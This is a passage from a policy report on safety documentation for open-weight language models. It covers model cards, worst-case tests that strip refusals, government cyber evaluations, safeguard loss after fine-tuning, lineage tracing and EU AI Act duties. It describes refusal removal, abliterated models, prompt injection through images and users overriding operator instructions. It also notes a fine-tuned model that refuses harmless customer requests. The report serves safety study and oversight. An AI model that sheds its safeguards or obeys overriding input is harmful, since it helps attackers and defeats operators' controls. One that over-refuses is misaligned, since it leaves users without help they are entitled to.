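The number of keywords depended much more on who had developed a model than on how many people used it. Models from Meta and Google tended to have many keywords, while Qwen models tended to have few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation (R² < 0.01). Chae and colleagues conclude that demand from users does not drive documentation. This is plausible, but every model in the sample was popular, so the study cannot show whether popular models have better cards than rarely downloaded ones.

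Keyword counts are also a crude measure of safety documentation. The word "capabilities" counts towards both information security and the chemical-to-nuclear category, so a card containing the phrase "improved coding capabilities" scores in both. "Environment" counts as environmental impact even if it refers to a software environment, and "synthetic", a common description of training data, counts as abusive content. The two highest totals are therefore probably too high. The GLM-5.3 card, which Z.AI published after the study, would score in at least four categories, although it includes no tests of the model's safeguards.

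A count scores a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" the same as a table of jailbreak results. It also misses tests that a developer reports in a separate paper, and it cannot show whether a statement is true. Chae and colleagues read the cards as well as counting words, and found that safety sections often relied on general disclaimers without explaining what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way that they had trained a model on another model's output, which can pass on the other model's refusal behavior. The researchers propose a standard safety card to fill these gaps.

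### Why developers document as they do

*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in the United States and the EU who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Fourteen fine-tuned existing models, so most were closer to the hobbyist in the refund example than to OpenAI.

Several developers doubted that anyone read about risks. One had described his team's ethical considerations at length but never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations. Another said people called such a section good but did not find it necessary. A developer of models for creative writing noticed that his users skipped the model card and asked him questions on Discord, a chat service.

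The developers also tended to report whatever was easy to measure. One tested his model for bias with FairFace, an established set of photographs, because it was simple to add to his code and other people had used it. He did not report how often the model made things up, because he rarely saw companies report it. Another considered toxicity and bias "way too hard" to document because they vary between cultures. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have measured both across cultures, so he may have overestimated the difficulty.

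Some developers withheld information on purpose. Those who had trained on copyrighted material might give the size of a dataset but leave out details that could expose them to a lawsuit. Others did not want to help competitors, and one asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses".

Developers also passed responsibility to whoever had trained the original model or whoever would deploy the new one. In the refund example, the hobbyist might assume that the original developer had covered bias and that the company would cover misuse, while the company might assume that the hobbyist had covered both.

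Individual colleagues could affect what a team documented. One team documented its model's environmental effects systematically because it had a member dedicated to the subject. Such individual influence may help explain why Chae and colleagues found such large differences between developers and no effect of popularity.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these motives are, and the study left out people who publish models without documenting them. The motives still matter for improving model cards, because a better template would help developers who don't know what to measure but would do little for those who are hiding something.

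### Testing what others could make of a model

Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses 980 of them. The 98% refusal rate measures a behavior that the developer trained into the model. It does not measure how useful the answers would be if the model stopped refusing, and people who have the weights can train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues report that this takes little effort with current safeguards. Most users would not need the skill to do it themselves, because one competent team can remove the refusals and publish the modified model for everyone else.

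With a hosted model, the same 98% is more reassuring, because the operator has other ways to stop misuse.

In a worst-case test, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, the developer removes the refusals, trains the model to be as capable as possible at a dangerous task, and measures how well it does. Two models that refuse 98% of requests can get very different results on this test, because one may know too little biology to help anyone make a weapon while the other gives expert advice. Tse and colleagues describe an ordinary test as a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, and an attack simulation as a tighter estimate of the upper bound. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models grow, which makes the ordinary test less informative for the largest releases.

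The developer still has to compare the result with older open models. If those already give an attacker the same help, a new one adds little danger. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss and found that, on most of its biology tests, existing open models performed nearly as well as the version it had deliberately made more dangerous. But every developer can use this argument in turn, and although each release may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase can be large. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the trend across releases as well.

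A worst-case test can also miss risks because it covers only the subjects the developer thought of. Attackers have years to work on a released model and may find a method the developer did not try. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data makes a model much harder to retrain for harm, but someone can still give it the missing information through a search tool.

The refund company needs to know whether fine-tuning on customer-support conversations and compressing the weights made its model easier for customers to trick, which a worst-case test does not measure. The original developer could estimate this before release by fine-tuning the model on several harmless datasets, compressing the results and repeating its normal safety tests. To use invented figures, the developer might then report on the card that the model resisted 97% of attempts to override its instructions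 as released, but only 85% after typical fine-tuning. Such figures would not describe the hobbyist's version exactly, but they would show the company that it should test its own copy before letting it issue refunds.

### Four releases compared

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 a year later and described it in a model card, *GLM-5.3*. The main document for Apertus 1.5 is a technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

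| | gpt-oss | GLM-5.3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, invented facts, bias, biology, hacking | Hacking ability only | Safety benchmarks, invented facts, excessive refusals, and manual tests in nine areas |
| Tests of modified versions | OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible | None | No section on deliberately retrained versions |
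| Known limits | Weaknesses in the test results, and a warning that some users must add protections | No section | A section on limitations |
| Updates | No promise | No promise | A way to reach people who register to download |

The gpt-oss card is the only one of these documents to report a worst-case test. It also reports that both gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models, at following the operator's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. This result would matter most to the refund company, because it is a good reason not to let gpt-oss issue refunds unsupervised.

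Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more cautiously than its card suggests. In August 2026 the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI also added safeguards against malicious requests and published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI is not a detached observer, since it later wrote its guide to open-weight risks together with Z.AI.

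The card gives readers some idea of the danger. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5. Z.AI calls the ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected, although Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model on hacking tasks.

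*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the weights came out after two weeks of safety evaluation with the partners. But the GLM-5.3 card omits what the partners found, how often the model refuses malicious requests, and whether the refusals survive further training. Tse and colleagues, a group of eight that includes three Z.AI employees, call worst-case testing a necessary step before releasing weights. By that standard, the card's most important omission is the result of such testing.

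The Apertus team tested its models by hand on subjects including weapons, hacking, child sexual abuse, harmful health advice and defamation of private individuals. One set of tests covered prompt injection through inputs other than text, such as an image containing hidden instructions. Such an attack would matter to a shop whose customers send photographs of damaged goods.

The team also published versions of Apertus 1.5 from several stages of training, including some from before the final stage, which aligns the model with its published principles. Anyone can download one of these earlier versions, so the final stage is a weak barrier to misuse. Publishing them also lets researchers compare the versions and measure what each stage contributed. OpenAI published only the finished gpt-oss models, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison.

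Apertus 1.5 has the best arrangement of the three for updates. People have to accept the acceptable use policy before downloading the model, and Xu and colleagues explain that the same process lets the team send updates to deployers. In the refund example, the hobbyist would get these updates, but the compressor and the company would not, because the Apache licence allows the hobbyist to publish a modified copy without asking anybody to register.

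The fourth release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the leading Chinese open model at the end of 2026. Its developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing, announced it in October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

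Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot announced the model in a launch post rather than a technical report, and that the post mostly lists benchmark gains. The post also explains how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it, an account Maier considers unusually frank. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) connects that decision to wider concern about AI-powered hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights.

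Leaving material out of a model's training data can protect modified versions as well as the original, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. The protection is probably limited here, because K3.1 Pro started from K3, and leaving material out of the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned. An attacker could also start from K3 itself, whose weights were already public. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the two models' scores after the same retraining on hacking tasks.

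Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own services and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. Maier notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Such a delay can still be useful, because outsiders can test the hosted model while the developer is able to change or withhold the weights.

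### Evaluations by governments and independent researchers

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used the delay to assess the model. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

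The agencies ran two main tests. On the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20 tasks. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

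K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Developers have little reason to publicise such a finding, but governments need it to decide how worried to be about a release.

The agencies compared K3 with American models whose safeguards they had switched off to measure what the models could do at most, but members of the public have to use those models with the safeguards on. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because the agencies did not retrain K3, their results show the least that an attacker could get from it.

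A US agency might also have an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind, but the ExploitBench figures do not look biased. Z.AI's own card gives almost identical scores of 32.2 for K3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. However, the figures soon became out of date as a guide to what open models could do, because Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 54.4 three weeks after the assessment.

CAISI had evaluated Chinese models before. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that they performed considerably worse and were less cost-effective, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That December, CAISI published an evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of its results, as percentages of tasks solved, were:

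| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |

CAISI's main conclusion was that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but still lagged behind leading American ones. It did lag behind GPT-5, but a company that wants to run a model on its own computers cannot use GPT-5 and would compare Kimi with gpt-oss. Kimi did better than gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's full table. CAISI acknowledged that Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier, but someone who read only the headline finding could easily miss this.

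CAISI's evaluation also measured political censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The evaluation did not cover jailbreaks or attempts to override an operator's instructions. CAISI chose subjects that matter to the US government, which differ from those a shop would test when choosing a customer-service model.

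Independent researchers can cover some of what governments leave out. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 for honesty, jailbreak resistance, persuasion and dangerous knowledge, among other things. It tested the model on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and a filter in place, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights with reasoning off and no filter. The results differed between the two set-ups, which shows that a safety result for Moonshot's service may not apply to someone who downloads the weights. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the filter caused, because the set-ups also differed in other ways.

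### What outsiders cannot find out

Outside evaluators can retrain an open-weight model and examine its internal workings, which they can rarely do with closed models. A well-funded institute could therefore run the worst-case test that a developer had skipped. Testing before release would be better, because the result could still affect the decision to release, but the evaluator would then need the developer's cooperation.

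Outsiders have much more trouble working out how the developer made the model. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 on its own platform, has as much technical expertise as almost any company in the field. Yet its card for K3 lists the size of the training data, the way Moonshot collected and labelled it, and the testing data as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA explains in the card that Moonshot's own card does not disclose the training datasets or those methods. An evaluator also could not tell from the weights which safety tests K3 had failed during development.

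Government bodies have to choose which models to test. CAISI picked DeepSeek and Kimi models because they were the strongest from China, and it is unlikely to examine a hobbyist's customer-support model.

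## Fine-tuned copies on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts many fine-tuned models like the hobbyist's customer-support model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face to study how models are derived from one another.

Someone who uploads a modified model can add a tag naming the original model and the type of change: fine-tuning, compression, a merge of several models, or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights loaded on top of an existing model. The researchers used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model. Five of those were fine-tuned and the rest were compressed, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had descendants of their own. Some other trees were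 nearly forty generations deep. In the refund example, the compressor's model is a grandchild of the developer's.

### How cards shrink

About 67% of the models had a card, compared with almost all of the 500 most-downloaded ones. Nearly every model with a declared relative had a card. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words, and some were only a few characters long.

Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with their children, the models derived from them, and found that the parent's model card was on average about twice as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because a parent with a thousand children appears in a thousand pairs. The comparison therefore gives great weight to popular models from large companies, whose cards few hobbyists could match. A short card can also be good. If someone who compresses a hobbyist's model states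 the compression settings in three sentences and links to the hobbyist's card, a reader knows what changed and where to find the rest.

About 30% of derivatives had model cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These words appeared on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not on those of merged or compressed models, which suggests that popular training programs write the cards. A program can record its own settings, such as the number of passes through the data, but somebody has to add by hand what the model is for and whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

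### Licences that get looser

In about 15% of 320,065 pairs of models where one was derived from the other, the derived model had a different licence from the original. Most of these changes were from company licences that restrict use, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to ordinary open-source licences.

Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the licence, and it forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't forbid particular uses. Someone who downloads the derivative would reasonably believe that they may use it for anything, although the person who modified the model probably had no right to give that permission. The downloader would also miss safety documentation, because the list of forbidden uses shows what the developer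 was worried about.

Laufer and colleagues think the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain some of the licence changes, since a hobbyist may pick a familiar licence without reading the parent model's.

### How many cards mention safety

The length of a model card does not show what it covers. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined the cards for derivatives of four small models from Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba, each with one to two billion weights. They kept only the cards that contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety, then had an AI model answer four yes-or-no questions about each one.

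| Derivatives in January 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Collected from Hugging Face | 2,688 |
| Passed the keyword filter | 1,298 |
| Card describes the task | 1,067 |
| Card describes the training method | 1,060 |
| Card names the training data | 362 |
| Card documents safety intentions or measures | 147 |
| Card does all four | 65 |

The 147 cards that mention safety are 11% of those that passed the filter and 5% of all the derivatives. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, 324 of 3,353 derivatives, or about 10%, had cards that mention safety.

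These counts are rough. The filter would have missed a card that discussed safety in words it did not search for, or perhaps in another language, so the true number could be above 147. The AI judge was a fairly small model, with eight billion weights, and the researchers checked only the highest-scoring cards by hand. The safety question was also broad. In the researchers' list of models chosen for testing, a card in which the author reports removing the model's refusals counts as having a safety note. This is an honest warning to readers, but it is hardly evidence that anyone tested the model.

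Even if the judge missed half of the relevant cards, about nine in ten derivatives of the small models would still have lacked safety documentation.

### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

The missing documentation matters more because a derivative can't be relied on to behave like its parent. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several studies of why. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights. If so, the hobbyist's harmless customer-support conversations could weaken the model's safeguards, because nearly every answer in them begins by agreeing to help.

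Han and Takahashi tested derivatives that other people had published. They used 15 public sets of test questions, five of which measured how well a model resists harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three AI models judged the answers, and the researchers converted the results into scores from 0 to 100. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.8 for safety, and the eight related models in its group averaged 50.9. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.0, and its four derivatives averaged slightly higher, at 64.7.

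The averages conceal large differences between individual models. The last two columns below show how far each derivative's score rose or fell compared with the original, in points:

| Derivative | Trained for | Safety note in card | Resisting harmful requests | Answering harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | Yes | −14.2 | −0.8 |
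| Instruct-v2-FC (Llama) | Operating other software | No | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | Removing refusals | Yes | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC (Llama) | Operating other software | Yes | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | Following instructions | No | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Programming | No | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | Following harmful examples | No | −2.7 | −18.6 |
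| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | Operating other software | Yes | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Three of these models were fine-tuned to operate other software, as the refund assistant does. One model's safety score fell by about one point, another's fell by almost six, and the third's rose by more than eighteen. The third also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, so its higher safety score may come partly from refusing more requests of all kinds. If a shop used it, it might turn away customers with ordinary complaints.

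The average loss among the Llama models is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the eight is the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta released without training it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. It is not a derivative of the Instruct model, and excluding it lowers the average loss from 4.9 points to 3.1. Two others, Aegis-SFT-DPO and a programming model, probably started from the base version too. In the layer that the researchers measured, the weights of both differed from the Instruct model's by 18.3%, the same as the base version's. If so, these two never had Meta's safety training. The remaining five lost only 0.9 points on average.

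The difference between the Llama and Qwen families also reversed in larger models. The safety scores of four Llama 3.1 8B derivatives rose by 1.4 points on average, while those of four Qwen3.5 27B derivatives fell by 2.3. These groups are too small to show that one company's models keep their safeguards better than another's.

The measurements are noisy. Oddly, the model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, less than one of the models trained to operate software. All three AI judges agreed on just 22% of about 276,000 answers, and Han and Takahashi found cases where the majority's label contradicted the opening words of the answer. They treat the sizes of the changes as approximate. But noise is less likely to explain differences of 13 points or more, which appear in both directions.

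A safety note on the model card did not help predict the result. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO documented using a content-safety dataset, yet their model scored far below the Instruct model. Han and Takahashi therefore want companies to test a derivative before they deploy it.

One test may not be enough, however. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports tests of 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models, made from two original models and two datasets. Some had the same training data and settings except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, but they still differed in how harmful their answers were. Scores also changed with the temperature, the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words. If the hobbyist retrains the model next month on the same conversations, last month's test results may no longer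 apply.

### A patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi also propose a partial repair. They measured how an original model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, and turned the difference into a small file of weight changes. Users can attach this file to any model descended from that original without retraining. For the small models, computing the file took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

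Across the eight Llama models, the patch raised the safety score by an average of 8.5 points and reduced the models' willingness to answer harmless requests by 2.1 points. Three of the eight were worse overall once the researchers included tests of hacking assistance and general ability. Publishing the patch also creates a risk, because anyone who reverses it can use it to weaken a model's refusals.

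A developer could use a patch like this to offer some help to people running modified copies, who would otherwise have to wait for each modifier to repeat the fine-tuning. The refund company could apply the patch without contacting the hobbyist, but it would need to know which family its model belongs to.

### Why ancestry is hard to establish

Hugging Face relies on uploaders to declare which model theirs was derived from. The declaration is optional and nobody verifies it (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*). Even an honest uploader may forget the tag or enter the wrong model, and a third person may re-upload someone else's model without its history. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of models on the site lacked information about their ancestry.

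The gaps affect the family-tree research too. If a hobbyist leaves the card and the parent tag blank, Laufer and colleagues would count the model as one with no relatives and no card. Some of the models without cards are therefore probably derivatives, and more documentation may be lost between parents and children than the trees show.

Weights provide some independent evidence that two models are related, because fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little. Similarity alone does not show which model came first, because the distance between two sets of weights is the same in either direction.

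Horwitz and colleagues tried to tell which of two related models was the parent by looking at extreme weight values, which tend to become rarer during fine-tuning. This worked well on families of image models that they had trained themselves. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on language models that other people had published, and it did much worse. It picked the right parent in 74% of pairs and found the original model in only 3 of 16 families.

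Li and colleagues get better results by comparing three related models instead of two. Their test treats each model as a point in space whose position depends on its weights. When two people fine-tune the same original on different data, their copies move away from it in different directions, usually close to a right angle because there are so many weights. Measured from the original, the two copies are therefore about 90 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0. Measured from one copy, the original and the other copy are only about 45 degrees apart if both copies moved equally far, which gives a cosine of 0.71. The test chooses the model with the lowest cosine as the parent.

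More generally, let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two children's changes, measured from the parent, and let λ be the size of the first child's change divided by that of the second. Measured from the first child, the cosine is (λ − ρ)/√(λ² + 1 − 2λρ). The parent's value is lower whenever ρ is less than λ/2, so the test can fail if the two children changed in similar ways or if one changed far less than the other. In the published models, the average cosine was 0.023 measured from the parent and 0.553 measured from the child. With a cosine of 0.023 from the parent, the test would fail only if one child changed less than about a twentieth as much as the other.

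The test correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of pairs drawn from 176 language models in 16 families. A variant of the test found the original model in all 16 families. The method was less accurate, at about 82%, at telling a parent and child from two siblings. It also worked after the researchers compressed models to 8 bits per weight, but they did not report a test at the roughly 4 bits used in the refund example.

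The method cannot identify which models went into a merge, and nobody has shown that it works against a modifier who deliberately disguises the weights. The researchers checked its results against the parent models that uploaders had declared, so they would have treated a false declaration as correct. The method also needs a set of related models to start from. An earlier test that compares models' outputs can help to assemble one. On the same collection, it recognised 146 of 160 true relatives and wrongly accepted one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

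Someone who can use a model only through another company's servers cannot examine its weights. To identify such a model's parent, Ogawa and colleagues use the probability that a model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants keep part of the increase. On 25 experimental families, their method chose the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a family of seven. But they tested it with the actual training examples, a known original and a complete list of the models in each family. A shop that rents the refund assistant would be unlikely to have the hobbyist's customer-support conversations.

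The refund company has the weights, so it could probably show that its model descends from the developer's. It could then find the original model card and any warnings the developer has published. It would find the hobbyist's model only if that model were still online and among those it compared with its own. No tracing method would show whether the hobbyist had repeated the safety tests.

### What Hugging Face asks of uploaders

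*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026), an interview study of people who modify image models, reports that Hugging Face encourages people to disclose the models, datasets and licences they built on. In practice, it requires little of this. A third of its models have no model card, and it has accepted tens of thousands of derivatives whose licences differ from those of the original models.

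Developers can also make people register or accept terms before downloading a model, as the Apertus 1.5 team does. Hugging Face leaves this choice to the developer.

Platforms such as Hugging Face can restrict or remove models that they consider likely to cause harm. The loss of safeguards alone does not seem to be enough reason to do so. Han and Takahashi obtained several of their test models from Hugging Face, even though the models' names or cards openly mentioned jailbreaks, the removal of refusals or training on harmful examples. Researchers use such models for legitimate work, as Han and Takahashi did. CivitAI, a site mainly for image models, publishes a more specific list of prohibited models, including those for certain depictions of minors and real people. It also recommends leaving minors out of the training data for any model that can generate sexual images.

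### Making the platform a gatekeeper

Hugging Face could demand more before it publishes a model. It hosts all three versions in the refund example, so it can reach the developer, the hobbyist and the compressor. Its position also matters more as people increasingly download models from intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Hugging Face employees, counted downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The lmstudio-community account, which republishes other developers' models in compressed form, had the largest share, at 16.4%. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. Many users may therefore never open the page where the original developer would post a warning.

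The extra work would fall mostly to amateurs. Of the 19 modifiers whom Kang and colleagues interviewed, 17 had other full-time jobs. Twelve agreed that platforms should ban models capable of serious harm. The other seven had doubts about strict rules, largely because they could not honestly promise that their models were safe. They did not know everything about the model they had started from and could not see what users did with the result. One tested other people's models with his own prompts before building on them, but he had no official procedure. Several wanted detailed instructions from the platform instead of broad prohibitions. All 19 lived in the United States and made image models, so people who fine-tune language models elsewhere may have different views.

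A compulsory safety section would probably produce a lot of empty text. Many modifiers already let their training software write the model card, and a hobbyist required to describe risks can just write "use responsibly". Strict rules might also drive people away from Hugging Face. Six of the 19 interviewees released their models only on private Discord servers, where Hugging Face cannot require a card or display a warning.

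The platform could avoid much of this by asking extra questions only about popular models. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site had at least 200 downloads, and that these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. About half of all downloads came from 2,875 models, each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week since 2020. Hugging Face could ask nothing extra at first upload and wait until a model became popular to ask the modifier which model they started from, what they changed, and whether they repeated any safety tests. "No" should be an acceptable answer to the last question. It takes a second to give, and the refund company would learn more from it than from a page of general disclaimers.

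The platform already stores the weights, so it could also run its own check of the declared parent. Li and colleagues needed about eight hours on one graphics processor for their 176 language models. At that rate, 2,875 models would take roughly 130 hours, though larger models would need longer. Testing the safeguards of popular derivatives would take more resources. Han and Takahashi's judges disagreed with each other, so the platform should probably be careful about turning the results into a pass or fail.

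A download threshold could exclude the compressor's file if only forty people had downloaded it, even though the refund company's losses depend on what it lets the assistant do, not on how many others chose the same model. For rarely downloaded models, the platform could rely on measures that require the hobbyist only to name the parent model in a tag. Training software could fill in that tag automatically, since it usually loads the parent by name. When a developer posts a warning, Hugging Face could display it on the page of every declared descendant, with a note that the flaw may or may not have survived the changes.

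If the hobbyist and the compressor in the refund example had both tagged the model they started from, the platform could show the warning on all three pages within minutes. The company would see it only if it visited the compressor's page again or had given the platform a contact address.

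## The EU AI Act's documentation duties and its open-source exemption

Hugging Face lets uploaders decide how much to write about a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this documentation but exempts many models released under a free licence from the most useful part. The developer in the refund example may therefore have to give the refund company little more than a short public description.

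The duties apply to "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computation its training took.

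The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A provider may be based outside the EU and may charge nothing, but the duties apply only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. When a developer uploads a model to a site like Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the provider. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

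### Four duties for model providers

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the article as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four duties. A provider must:

- (a) write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request
- (b) write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, keep it up to date, and make it available to them
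- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- (d) publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models

Providers have to keep the documents under (a) and (b) up to date throughout the model's life, which in the Commission's view includes its use as well as its development and sale. People may use open weights for years after the developer has moved on to other models. If a developer without an exemption learned of the refund phrasing eight months after release, it would have to check whether its account of the model's limitations was still accurate.

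The authorities can ask for more than companies receive. According to the European Commission's Q&A, the documents for the authorities cover the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Those for companies cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type and origin of its data. They must also give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. But only duty (a) explicitly mentions evaluation results. The refund company might therefore learn that customers can sometimes override the operator's instructions, but not how often this happened in tests.

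The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers providers a standard, voluntary way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the documents for companies and authorities and labels each item as meant for companies, the AI Office or national authorities. Providers disclose the items for authorities, including training computation and energy use, only when an authority asks for them.

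Two entries on the form would be especially useful in the refund example: evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the files, and the names of any general-purpose models it was built from. If the hobbyist and the compressor had both filled in the form, the company could have traced its model back to the developer. But neither is likely to be a provider, and the transparency chapter does not apply to models that qualify for the open-source exemption.

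If a provider signs the Code, the Commission mainly checks whether the provider follows it, and may take the provider's commitments into account when setting a fine. Providers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply, and may receive more requests for information. Meta, whose Llama models have many derivatives, refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

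### What the exemption waives

Article 53(2) removes duties (a) and (b) if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. A developer outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, because publishing a model's weights does not show what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

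The exemption covers updating documentation as well as writing it, because both waived duties include the words "keep up-to-date". An exempt developer that discovers the refund phrasing has no duty under Article 53 to tell anyone.

The developer must still publish information about the model's use. In the European Commission's view, this must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities, its limitations, and the technical means that companies need to build it into a system. In practice this amounts to a short model card. A developer that published nothing about limitations would have a weak claim to the exemption. The GLM-5.3 card has no section on limitations, so Z.AI could not safely rely on it alone. The Commission's guidelines do not ask for safety-test results or an account of how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

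Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with whichever duties apply to them. These models include many of those that hobbyists have modified most, such as Llama 3.1.

The exemption does not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others because of their capabilities or impact. Providers of these models must also:

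- test them, including by simulating attacks
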